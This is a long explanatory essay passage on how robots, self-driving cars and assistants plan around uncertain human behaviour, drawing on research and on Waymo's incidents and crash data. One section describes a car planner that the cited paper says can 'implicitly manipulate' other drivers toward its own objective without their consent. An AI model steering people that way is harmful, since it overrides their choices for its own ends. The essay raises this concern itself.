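Belief tracking can also help an agent work with someone whose plans it does not know. In *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025) simulated a person and an agent sharing nine tasks in a maze. After each of the person's moves, the agent updated the probability that the person was heading for each remaining task. The researchers trained the agent's policy on these probabilities, so it learned how to act when it was unsure of the person's goal as well as when it knew.

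This agent earned an average reward of 775, compared with 769 for the best alternative. Each step reduced the reward by two points, so the lead was equal to about three steps. It grew when the simulated person chose tasks less rationally. The agent earned 773 with no information about the person's intention and would have earned 776 if it had always known it, so inferring the intention added only about two points. Inference added nine points, from 754 to 763, for an agent that treated its best guess as certain. Learning to act under uncertainty seems to have helped more than reducing it, at least in this maze. The simulated person also behaved as the agent's model assumed, so the experiment did not test what happens when the agent's hypotheses leave out the true one.

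Other researchers have focused on people who act erratically. In *Uncertainty-Aware Opponent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use "opponent" to mean any other player, including a partner. Their agent learns from two networks, one that predicts the opponent's exact next action and one that predicts a range of possible actions. It also learns how the opponent's behaviour changes the game.

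They tested the agent in cooperative, competitive and mixed games against simulated opponents that followed a version of the noisily rational model. The most erratic opponents took an unexpected action 60.4% of the time, and a steadier group 35.1%. The agent beat the alternatives against both groups, with a larger lead against the more erratic one. It also did better in Overcooked, the cooking game, but its partners there were programs built from recordings of human play rather than live people. These tests represent the erratic driver in the merge better than the driver who closes every gap on purpose, because the second driver's behaviour is not noisy.

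### False alarms and late alarms

An agent that tracks its confidence in a model can doubt a good model or trust a bad one for too long. Lu and colleagues saw both kinds of problem with their robot. It was too cautious around several people because its forecasts filled most of the free space in the room, so they ruled out fast movement by anyone standing still. The robot also had near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. Ruling out fast movement could make these mismatches worse, because the robot would not predict that someone standing still might suddenly start running.

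The same errors could occur outside robotics. A negotiating program raises a false alarm if it mistakes a slow typist for a buyer who is about to leave. It raises the alarm too late if it makes three concessions before flagging that the buyer's rival offers may be invented. An assistant that overlooks the ambiguity in a request also detects the problem too late.

In driving, late alarms are hard to avoid because a failing predictor may give no sign of failing. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, note that its forecasts can still look plausible, and its stated uncertainty may not rise. They therefore monitor its actual errors. These vary even in normal traffic, between a low level in routine driving and a higher one in complicated situations, so a single large error proves little. Their detector compares the pattern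 of errors in each block of 50 observations with the normal pattern, and keeps a running score:

new score = max(0, old score + difference from the normal pattern − allowance)

The allowance is about the size of the difference in normal driving, so ordinary variation tends to cancel out while a lasting change keeps raising the score. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. In theory this tradeoff is favorable, because the guaranteed average time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the upper limit on the delay grows only in proportion to it.

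False alarms were still common. When set to catch 95% of departures, the detector also flagged 24% of normal cases on highways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense city traffic. The best earlier detector flagged 36%, 43% and 51%. At comparable false-alarm rates, the new detector also cut the detection delay by 15–35%. Guo and Su created the departures by shifting recorded paths by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction error, so real departures may be easier or harder to detect.

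False alarms matter more when real departures are rare. In Waymo's sample of driving logs, roughly one mile in three thousand contained an odd situation. If a detector flagged 24% of the normal miles, it would raise about 720 false alarms for each odd mile. This is a rough illustration, because Guo and Su did not count by the mile and studied a different kind of departure. Still, a car that braked at every alarm would brake mostly for people behaving normally.

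Detection also takes longer when the agent has no information about what kind of departure to expect. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the delay was 8.2 time steps when the detector had information about how the errors would change, and 12.4 when it did not. The false-alarm rate stayed about the same because the detector sets it using data from normal driving.

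Even when an agent promptly and correctly detects unexpected behavior, that behavior may not be dangerous. Rao and colleagues compared the 5% of nuScenes cases that were hardest to predict with the 5% that had the highest collision risk. Of the cases in the two groups combined, 1.4% belonged to both, compared with about 2.6% expected by chance. In this dataset, then, the hardest cases to predict were no more likely than others to be among the riskiest. A driver who follows too closely at a steady speed is easy to predict, so an agent has to check for that danger separately.

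## Planning when the prediction may be wrong

An agent that doubts its forecast still has to act. In a common method called *receding horizon control*, the agent scores every path it could take. The score is usually the path's length plus a large penalty for hitting anyone. The agent averages each path's score over all the futures in the forecast, takes the first step of the path with the lowest average, then observes again and recalculates.

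Frequent replanning can make up for a poor model of human behavior. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes an online study in which 234 people each worked with a simulated robot to visit a set of targets by the shortest route. The robot assumed its partner would follow the best joint plan, which people rarely do. Teams still finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after each target the person reached than when it kept to its original plan. But replanning doesn't help if every path looks too dangerous to start on.

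### The freezing robot problem

In a dense crowd, a robot may judge every path forward unsafe and stop, even though a person could walk through. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the "freezing robot" problem. One cause is that forecasts become less certain further into the future. If a robot's estimate of someone's walking speed could be off by half a metre per second, its forecast of their position four seconds ahead could be off by two metres in either direction, so the possible positions of just a few people can fill a corridor.

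*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk, so better prediction does not solve the problem. Suppose four people are walking down a corridor shoulder to shoulder. They would move apart for someone coming the other way, but a robot that predicts their paths without considering its own effect on them finds no way through. As more people enter a fixed area, their paths fill the floor and even the robot's best path keeps getting worse. Uncertainty about where people will walk can only make it worse still.

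Trautman and Krause's remedy is to model people as making room too. The robot treats itself as a member of the crowd and forecasts everyone's paths together, including its own. It starts from separate forecasts for each person. Then it adjusts the probability of each combination of paths, multiplying it by this factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two walkers, h sets the safety margin, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. At α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if both are in the same spot, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.99 if they are 3h apart. This makes combinations in which people collide very unlikely and leaves those in which everyone shifts a little. The robot picks the most probable combination and follows its own path in it.

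Trautman rejects the simpler prediction that people will give way to any path the robot chooses, because it would make the robot "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, nobody has priority, and evidence can override the expectation of cooperation. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the forecast changes and the robot goes around them. This works for a robot that can stop in half a second, as Trautman's could. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs more than a second and about six metres to stop, even with hard braking, so it has less margin for error in predicting whether a driver will cooperate.

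In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over 488 runs, a robot tried to cross six metres of the cafeteria. An operator stopped it if it came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other, and the researchers counted those runs as unsafe. A planner that predicted people's paths separately from the robot's was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the joint model.

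Part of this difference arose because the joint model had more of its runs when the cafeteria was emptier. With the other planner's mix of crowd densities, the joint model's unsafe rate would have been about 32%, still only half the other planner's rate. The operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people moved. Both planners usually failed above 0.8 people per square metre.

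The planner without cooperation was unsafe partly because it kept the robot close to the walls to stay out of people's way. The robot could not steer precisely enough to do that without risking a collision.

### Limiting the chance of a collision

Another approach is to set a limit on risk. The agent discards every plan whose chance of a collision is above the limit and chooses the fastest of those left. Fisac and colleagues set the limit for their drone at a 1% chance of a collision at any moment.

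Trautman and colleagues included a simple planner of this kind in the cafeteria test. It moved only straight towards its goal, at one of six speeds from 0 to 0.3 metres per second. Ten times a second, it predicted where people would be half a second later and chose the fastest speed that was not too risky. It had no unsafe runs, but when the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped moving forward and in effect waited for the lunch crowd to leave. Trautman and colleagues add that people find a motionless robot hard to interpret, since it could be waiting for them or switched off.

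In the merge, a limit on collision risk makes the car more cautious as the driver seems more likely to refuse to let it in. Suppose that if the car goes and the driver refuses, they collide 5% of the time. The agent with three hypotheses about the driver began with a 13% chance of refusal, so going carries a 0.65% risk of collision, and the car goes if the limit is 1%. After the driver has closed one gap, the chance of refusal is about 49% and the risk is about 2.5%, so the car waits.

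A 1% limit is far too loose for real traffic, because a car that merged ten times a day at that risk would crash about every ten days. A limit of one in a million seems more sensible, but it requires forecasts that are accurate about events that rare. Chen and colleagues found that a bell curve badly underestimates extreme accelerations, so a planner that relied on one could be far over its limit while calculating that it was well within it.

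### Assuming only reasonable behaviour

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) is by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes no more than one fatal accident per billion hours, and that any change to the software would mean starting again. They propose rules that do not depend on such small probabilities.

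They also argue that no car can be completely safe. A car surrounded by others cannot avoid a crash if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to rule that out is to stay off the road. Their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), are therefore meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can cope with other people's reasonable mistakes. They take this standard from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others.

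RSS formalises five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others have not given it. They should be careful where they cannot see well, and should avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

For the rule about the car in front, the minimum safe distance is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

The rear car travels at speed *v* and the front car at *w*. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than *B*. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

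Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second. The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 5. The front car brakes at up to 8. The rear car covers 5.4 metres and reaches 11.5 metres per second before it starts braking, and then needs another 13.2 metres to stop. The front car stops in 6.3 metres. The safe distance is therefore 5.4 + 13.2 − 6.3, or about 12 metres.

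When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has half a second to respond. It must then brake at 5 metres per second squared or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not brake harder than assumed or reverse. The gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room for the required response. With several cars nearby, the automated car calculates the limit each one places on its acceleration and follows the strictest.

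*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a computer-checked proof for this part of RSS, which covers cars ahead and behind. Proving that a whole automated car is safe is much harder. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes such a proof as the ultimate goal of RSS and discusses what is still missing.

The distance depends heavily on how hard the car in front might brake. In the table, both cars travel at the same speed, and the other values are the same as in the example.

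| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe distance at 10 m/s | Safe distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 10 m | 31 m |
| 8 m/s² | 12 m | 44 m |
| 10 m/s² | 14 m | 52 m |
| No limit | 19 m | 83 m |

If the car assumes no limit on how hard other vehicles can brake, it treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. If it assumes a limit of 8 m/s², it follows at 44 metres on a fast road. If the vehicle ahead then brakes at 10 m/s², the gap could be up to 8 metres too short.

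Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, because the values determine what any driver, human or automated, may assume about others. The engineering organisation IEEE took a similar approach in its 2022 standard, IEEE 2846. The standard lists the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a car's safety model must include assumptions about, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but it does not set the values.

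RSS does not depend on why a person does something odd. The automated car responds the same way to a driver who brakes hard because of a text message as to one who brakes for a dog. But behaviour outside RSS's assumptions can still cause a crash, even if the automated car is not to blame.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a car should change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, since such a car would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation not to drive aggressively combined with permission to drive assertively. The line between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a society accepts, so the same car might need different parameter values in different places.

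### Counting on the person to react

A planner can also take advantage of people's reactions to it. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) starts from the observation that a car's actions affect other drivers whether or not the planner allows for it. The paper's planner uses these effects to get other drivers to do things that help the car.

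Dragan, who worked on both papers, sets out the calculation in two steps. For each plan the car could follow, it predicts what the driver would do in response:

driver's response to a plan = the action that is best for the driver if the car follows that plan

It then chooses the plan that is best for the car, given that response. The car carries out the first step, observes what happens and recalculates. The researchers estimate what is best for a driver by working out which aims would explain the choices people make in recordings of their driving, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

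In the merge, edging into the lane makes closing the gap less attractive to the other driver, who now risks a scrape. Suppose this lowers the value of closing the gap from 1 to −1, while letting the car in is still worth 2. A perfectly rational driver lets the car in either way. For a noisily rational driver with β = 1, the chance of letting it in rises from 73% to 95%.

The planner produced signals that nobody had programmed into it. In one case the car blocked two lanes so that a driver would move to a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner with people in a driving simulator, and the car's actions largely had the intended effect on them. According to Dragan, the car did significantly better than one that treated drivers as moving obstacles.

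The method assumes that the driver notices the car and treats its plan as fixed. A driver reading a text has not seen the car, so edging forward does not change their behaviour. The driver following a friend's car, who valued closing the gap at 5, now values it at 3. At β = 1, that driver still refuses 73% of the time. A driver could also work out that the car will back off if they hold their position, but the planner does not account for this. It is also unclear whether the car's influence would last once drivers had met such cars many times.

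*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) defends the assumption because it avoids an endless loop in which each driver reasons about the other. The paper treats the car as a leader and the driver as a follower who observes what the car does. Each automated car influences only one driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. The paper acknowledges that such a car can "implicitly manipulate" the driver. That may be harmless when it gets someone to change lanes, but the driver has not agreed to it, and the car is pursuing its own objective.

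An agent can make relying on a driver less dangerous by first checking whether they are paying attention. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the planner so that it sometimes acts to learn about the driver, for example by inching forward to see how attentive they are. This worked significantly better than passively watching.

Suppose the car initially puts the chance that the driver is attentive at 90%. An attentive driver slows down 80% of the time when the car inches forward, while a distracted one happens to slow down 10% of the time. If the driver doesn't slow down, the chance that they are distracted rises from 10% to 33%. If the car inches forward again and the driver still doesn't slow down, it rises to 69%. Inching forward takes a few seconds, but the car gets this information before it commits to the merge.

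### Assuming the worst and asking for help

Sometimes an agent can let another person decide. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assumes the worst within reason and sometimes lets a human mentor choose for it.

The agent has a list of models of how the world works and a degree of belief in each. A number between 0 and 1 sets its pessimism. (Cohen and Hutter call this number β, but it is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.) A 90% pessimistic agent takes models from most to least probable until they cover more than 90% of its belief. It rates each plan by how well the plan does under the worst of those models for that plan, then picks the plan with the best rating.

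The merging agent originally believed the driver was 85% likely to be reliable, 10% likely to be erratic and 5% likely to prefer closing the gap. Suppose going is worth 0.9 with a reliable driver, 0.6 with an erratic one and 0.1 with one who prefers to close the gap, while waiting is always worth 0.4. At 90% pessimism, the agent considers only the reliable and erratic drivers. Going is worth at least 0.6, so it goes. At 95% pessimism, it considers all three and waits, because going could be worth as little as 0.1. After the driver closes one gap, the agent's belief is spread so evenly that it considers all three at either level and waits.

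To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, with probabilities that match how strongly it believes each. It then calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero. Suppose the mentor would achieve 0.9 and the agent would achieve 0.4 by waiting. If the agent draws the margin evenly from between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example, it defers to the mentor a quarter of the time.

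Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of it asking falls towards zero. They also prove that if a type of event has never happened and is not too complex to describe, a pessimistic enough agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it, though they do need some idea of how complex it could be.

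These proofs assume that the true model of the world is on the agent's list, but for a merging car it may not be. Cohen and Hutter can make the list long enough to include a model of every world a computer could simulate, but no real computer could then run the agent.

Cohen, posting on the Alignment Forum as michaelcohen (2020), doubts that the agent would be very useful if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that the agent might always defer to its mentor. A practical version would also need the mentor to be available whenever the agent asks, which is hard to guarantee when an unfamiliar situation affects a whole fleet at once, as the San Francisco power cut did.

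### Advice the user may ignore

An assistant that gives advice has less control than a self-driving car, because the user decides whether to follow the advice. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that the best policy for doing a task is generally not the best policy for advising someone on it.

In one example, a user makes up to two choices. Going left at the start earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best policy is to go right twice. An inexperienced user goes left at the start, but would choose at random if they reached the second choice.

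Suppose the assistant recommends going right both times, and the user follows each piece of advice with probability p. The user ignores the first suggestion with probability 1 − p and earns 0.5. If they follow it, they earn 1 with probability p at the next choice. Otherwise they choose at random there, which earns zero on average. The expected result is:

(1 − p) / 2 + p²

This is better than 0.5 only if p is above one half. At p = 0.8 the user earns 0.74 on average. At p = 0.25 they earn about 0.44, less than with no advice, because the assistant has led them to a place where they need its help but will probably not take it. If p is below one half, the assistant should recommend going left.

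Similar problems arise in software. Suppose an assistant advises a user to take a database offline and then run a repair. If the user takes it offline but doesn't run the repair, they are worse off than before.

Dieckow and Murena's assistant does not know in advance how the user behaves. It keeps a range of guesses about how often the user follows advice and what they do otherwise, updates these guesses after each action, and suggests what would work best given them. The researchers tested it on simulated users who had to reach a target on a grid but were attracted or repelled by landmarks along the way. When users followed advice no more than 30% of the time, it did much better than an assistant that always suggested the best move for the task. It did about as well as one that knew exactly how the user behaved.

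The biggest losses came from greatly overestimating how often users would follow advice. In another test, each suggestion made users less willing to listen, and the assistant could stay silent. It learned to give advice only when it mattered most. All the users in these tests were simulated, and real people may ignore advice for reasons the simulated users didn't have.

### The case against always yielding

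People can also learn an agent's policy and take advantage of it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse what happens when pedestrians know that automated cars will avoid any risk of hitting them.

Crossing in front of a car resembles the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. Suppose a pedestrian gains b by crossing now and loses L if the car hits them. If the chance that the car does not stop is p, crossing is worth (1 − p)b − pL on average. This is better than waiting, which is worth zero, if:

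p < b / (b + L)

With b = 1 and L = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. If human drivers fail to stop one time in 200, or 0.5%, the pedestrian waits. A car that always stops has p = 0, so it deters nobody, however bad a collision would be. Drivers who risk only a dented door are harder to deter than pedestrians. With L = 50, cutting in is worthwhile if the chance of a collision is below about 2%.

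Manufacturers can't easily make their cars less predictable. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, an article in Maclean's, points out that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles, which gives them a strong reason to build cars that always stop. Millard-Ball expects automated cars to be slow in cities as a result, which could hold back their adoption. In the blog post *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050. But UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university, also reports the more hopeful prediction that cities could become better places to walk.

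The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that the argument assumes pedestrians can tell which cars are automated. If they cannot, they have to judge the risk from the average car. Suppose again that human drivers fail to stop 0.5% of the time. Crossing in front of a random car then becomes worthwhile only once about 80% of cars are automated. But driverless taxis covered in sensors are easy to recognise, so this uncertainty may not protect them much.

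Another reply is that a penalty milder than a crash can also deter people. Fox, Camara and colleagues, who have studied similar games between cars and pedestrians, suggest smaller penalties, such as a car coming close enough to make the pedestrian uncomfortable. A small penalty can work if it is likely enough. If a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing and loses 2 from a fright, the fright is a sufficient deterrent when it happens more than half the time.

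The law can work the same way where crossing is illegal. A fine of 50 deters this pedestrian if the chance of having to pay it is above 2%. Social disapproval is a weaker penalty but needs no police, and some people will wait because they do not want to hold up strangers. Where pedestrians have the right of way, however, the car is supposed to stop, and making them afraid to cross would take away that right.

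Penalties also don't deter someone who isn't thinking about the consequences, such as a child running after a ball. The car has to stop for the child, and it often cannot tell in time whether a person stepping into the road is careless or counting on it to brake. Sounding the horn does little harm if the car has guessed wrong, but driving close to people to frighten them could injure someone who stumbles.

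## Setting how far an automated car gives way

For years, Waymo's driverless taxis gave way more readily than most human drivers. Bindley describes cars that let the other driver go first when both reached a stop sign at the same time. One regular passenger avoided taking them to downtown San Francisco because she had once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture.

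Hesitation could also get a car hit. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's serious crashes from February to August 2025. In one, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to merge into the right-hand lane, but a stopped car blocked it and it halted partly in each lane. A driver behind scraped the Waymo's side while trying to get past, and its passenger reported a minor injury.

In 2025 Waymo made its cars more assertive so that they would disrupt traffic less. Ludwick, the product director, gave Bindley the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic either. A human driver would cross the line to get round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

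Most of the other evidence about what changed comes from eyewitnesses. In September 2025 a driver saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. At a four-way stop, another Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign, but could not ticket it because it had no driver. EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* reports that a California law due in July 2026 would make the operating company liable for such violations.

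The evidence for rolling stops is weaker. One resident told Bindley that a friend had described a Waymo slowing at an intersection without stopping, but Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Ludwick would not comment on individual incidents, so it is unclear which of them involved behavior the company intended. A more assertive policy would explain the four-way stop, but the car that made the U-turn may have failed to detect the sign.

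### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street and met a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away down the other side. NHTSA, the federal regulator for vehicle safety, opened an inquiry on 17 October.

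Waymo traced this kind of incident to a bad prediction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company says its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. This feature did not cause the problem until Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path.

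Waymo rolled out that software widely in mid-September, finished correcting it on 17 November and declared a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. A feature meant to make the cars more considerate had led them to drive past children at a bus stop. A car's model of people therefore affects how far it gives way, even if nobody changes its rules for yielding.

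The incidents continued after the correction. A letter listing 19 incidents in Austin requested that Waymo stop driving there at the start and end of the school day, and Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked the company whether it would.

One later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo that met a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and while waiting it sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

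This car followed a conservative policy, since it stopped and asked before going on. Its mistake came from the person it consulted. Cohen and Hutter's proofs compare their cautious agent with its human mentor, so they give little assurance when the mentor is wrong.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

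### The California freeway ban

Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November, three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In a second incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

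Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had now halted its California freeway rides twice in 2026.

The construction incidents probably had little to do with assertiveness. Earlier in 2026, NHTSA had acknowledged a recall of Waymo software that could let cars enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. The planned remedy was to make the cars detect and avoid such zones. A car that doesn't recognise a closure will drive into it however readily it yields to other drivers. The attempt to pass the patrol cars is harder to interpret. The car may have failed to recognise what the officers were doing, or it may have treated them as slow traffic to overtake.

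### The crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It bases the estimate on police reports and mileage data from the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also allows for the 32% that drivers do not report to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

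By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 183 crashes with an injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that average drivers would have had over that distance. These figures include crashes that were other people's fault. They leave out freeways, so they can't be used to judge the California ban.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, published its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents off public roads, and judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% lower than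 that of human drivers in the same places.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Its overall rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the reduction Waymo reported.

The IIHS data end in 2024, before Waymo made its cars more assertive, so they can't show how that change affected crashes, but they provide a baseline. The more cautious cars already had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so assertive driving can't be the main reason for the low rate.

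### Whether assertive driving changed the record

Waymo reported 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers up to June 2025 and 82% fewer up to June 2026. Both percentages come from cumulative totals, so both include the first 96 million miles. Measuring the later period alone requires subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones.

The table does this for crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, because Understanding AI gives the counts of those crashes up to June 2025. The later rows use Waymo's published totals up to December 2025 and for June 2026.

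| Period | Driverless miles | Airbag crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's airbag crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to June 2025 | 96 million | 159 | 34 | 79% |
| July to December 2025 | 75 million | 119 | 14 | 88% |
| January to June 2026 | 101 million | 159 | 32 | 80% |

In the year after June 2025, Waymo had 46 airbag crashes where human drivers would have had about 278, a reduction of 83%. That is slightly better than before, but the counts are so small that the change from the earlier period could be anything from a halving of Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers to a rise of about 20%. The reduction in injury crashes was also steady, at 82% up to the end of 2025 and about 83% in the first half of 2026.

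The subtraction is approximate because Waymo can revise its estimate for human drivers with each release. July 2025 is also a rough dividing line, since Bindley's article gives no date for the change and Waymo may have made it gradually.

Other things changed at the same time. Phoenix accounted for 48% of Waymo's driving up to June 2025, based on the mileage by city that EVMagz lists, but only about 26% in the following year, as the company expanded elsewhere. Waymo (2026) adds that it had begun serving airports, connected its service area around San Francisco and gathered enough data to include Atlanta. Comparing each area with its own human drivers corrects for some of this, but not for the many other software changes that Waymo made alongside the change in driving style.

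The figures make it unlikely that assertive driving doubled the rate of serious crashes, but they can't show whether it made the cars slightly safer or slightly more dangerous.

Crash totals would also miss some harm that assertive driving might cause. Waymo counts a crash only if its own car made contact, to match how vehicles are counted in police data. If a Waymo cut in and another driver swerved into a barrier to avoid it, neither Waymo's total nor the human estimate would include the Waymo. A car that drove past a school bus without hitting anyone would not appear in the totals either.

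Minor crashes might have been more informative, because there are more of them, but the federal reporting rules changed on 16 June 2025. Waymo (2025) explains that companies no longer have to report an injury-free crash with damage of $1,000 or less, unless it involved a single vehicle or the automated car struck something. A gentle bump into the back of a stopped Waymo may now go unreported. A fall in reported bumps of this kind since mid-2025 could therefore be due to either the new rules or less hesitant cars.

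### What caution costs

If overcaution causes crashes, they are most likely to be ones where another driver hits the car from behind. About 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes up to June 2026 (48%) were front-to-rear, compared with an expected 17% for human drivers. Waymo still had 48% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, but this was the smallest reduction among the crash types for which it reports a significant difference. At intersections, it had 96% fewer crashes.

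Understanding AI read the reports on all 45 Waymo crashes from mid-February to mid-August 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 19 of them, someone rear-ended a stationary Waymo. In seven more, someone rear-ended a moving Waymo, which in five cases was travelling at less than 3 miles per hour near an intersection. None of the 45 involved a Waymo rear-ending another vehicle.

Not all 26 of these crashes can be blamed on caution. In one typical case, the Waymo had stopped at a red light, as any driver should. But in Phoenix, a Waymo braked suddenly for a cat, and several cars behind ran into it and each other, setting off an airbag. A driver less concerned about hitting the cat might have avoided the pile-up, although it is unclear from Waymo's report whether the car could have detected the cat earlier and braked more gently.

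If less hesitation prevents rear-end crashes, these crashes should have become rarer after Waymo's cars began driving more assertively. Up to the end of 2025, Waymo had 57 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 102, a reduction of 44%. In the first half of 2026 it had 31 where they would have had 67, a reduction of 54%. This fits that idea, but the difference between the two reductions could easily be chance. The first period also includes several months of assertive driving.

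Stopped cars can also block streets, as they did during the San Francisco power cut, and delay ambulances. In early March 2026, a driverless Waymo reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such a delay can lead to a death without causing a crash, so the death may not appear in Waymo's data, which comes from the crash reports that federal rules require.

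Driving around an obstacle also has risks. On 23 January 2026, near an elementary school in Santa Monica, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and a Waymo hit the child. Waymo reported minor injuries to NHTSA, which opened an inquiry. A car that passes double-parked vehicles more often will also pass more places where a child could be hidden from view, though this incident does not show that a more cautious setting would have prevented the collision.

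### What to measure before and after a change

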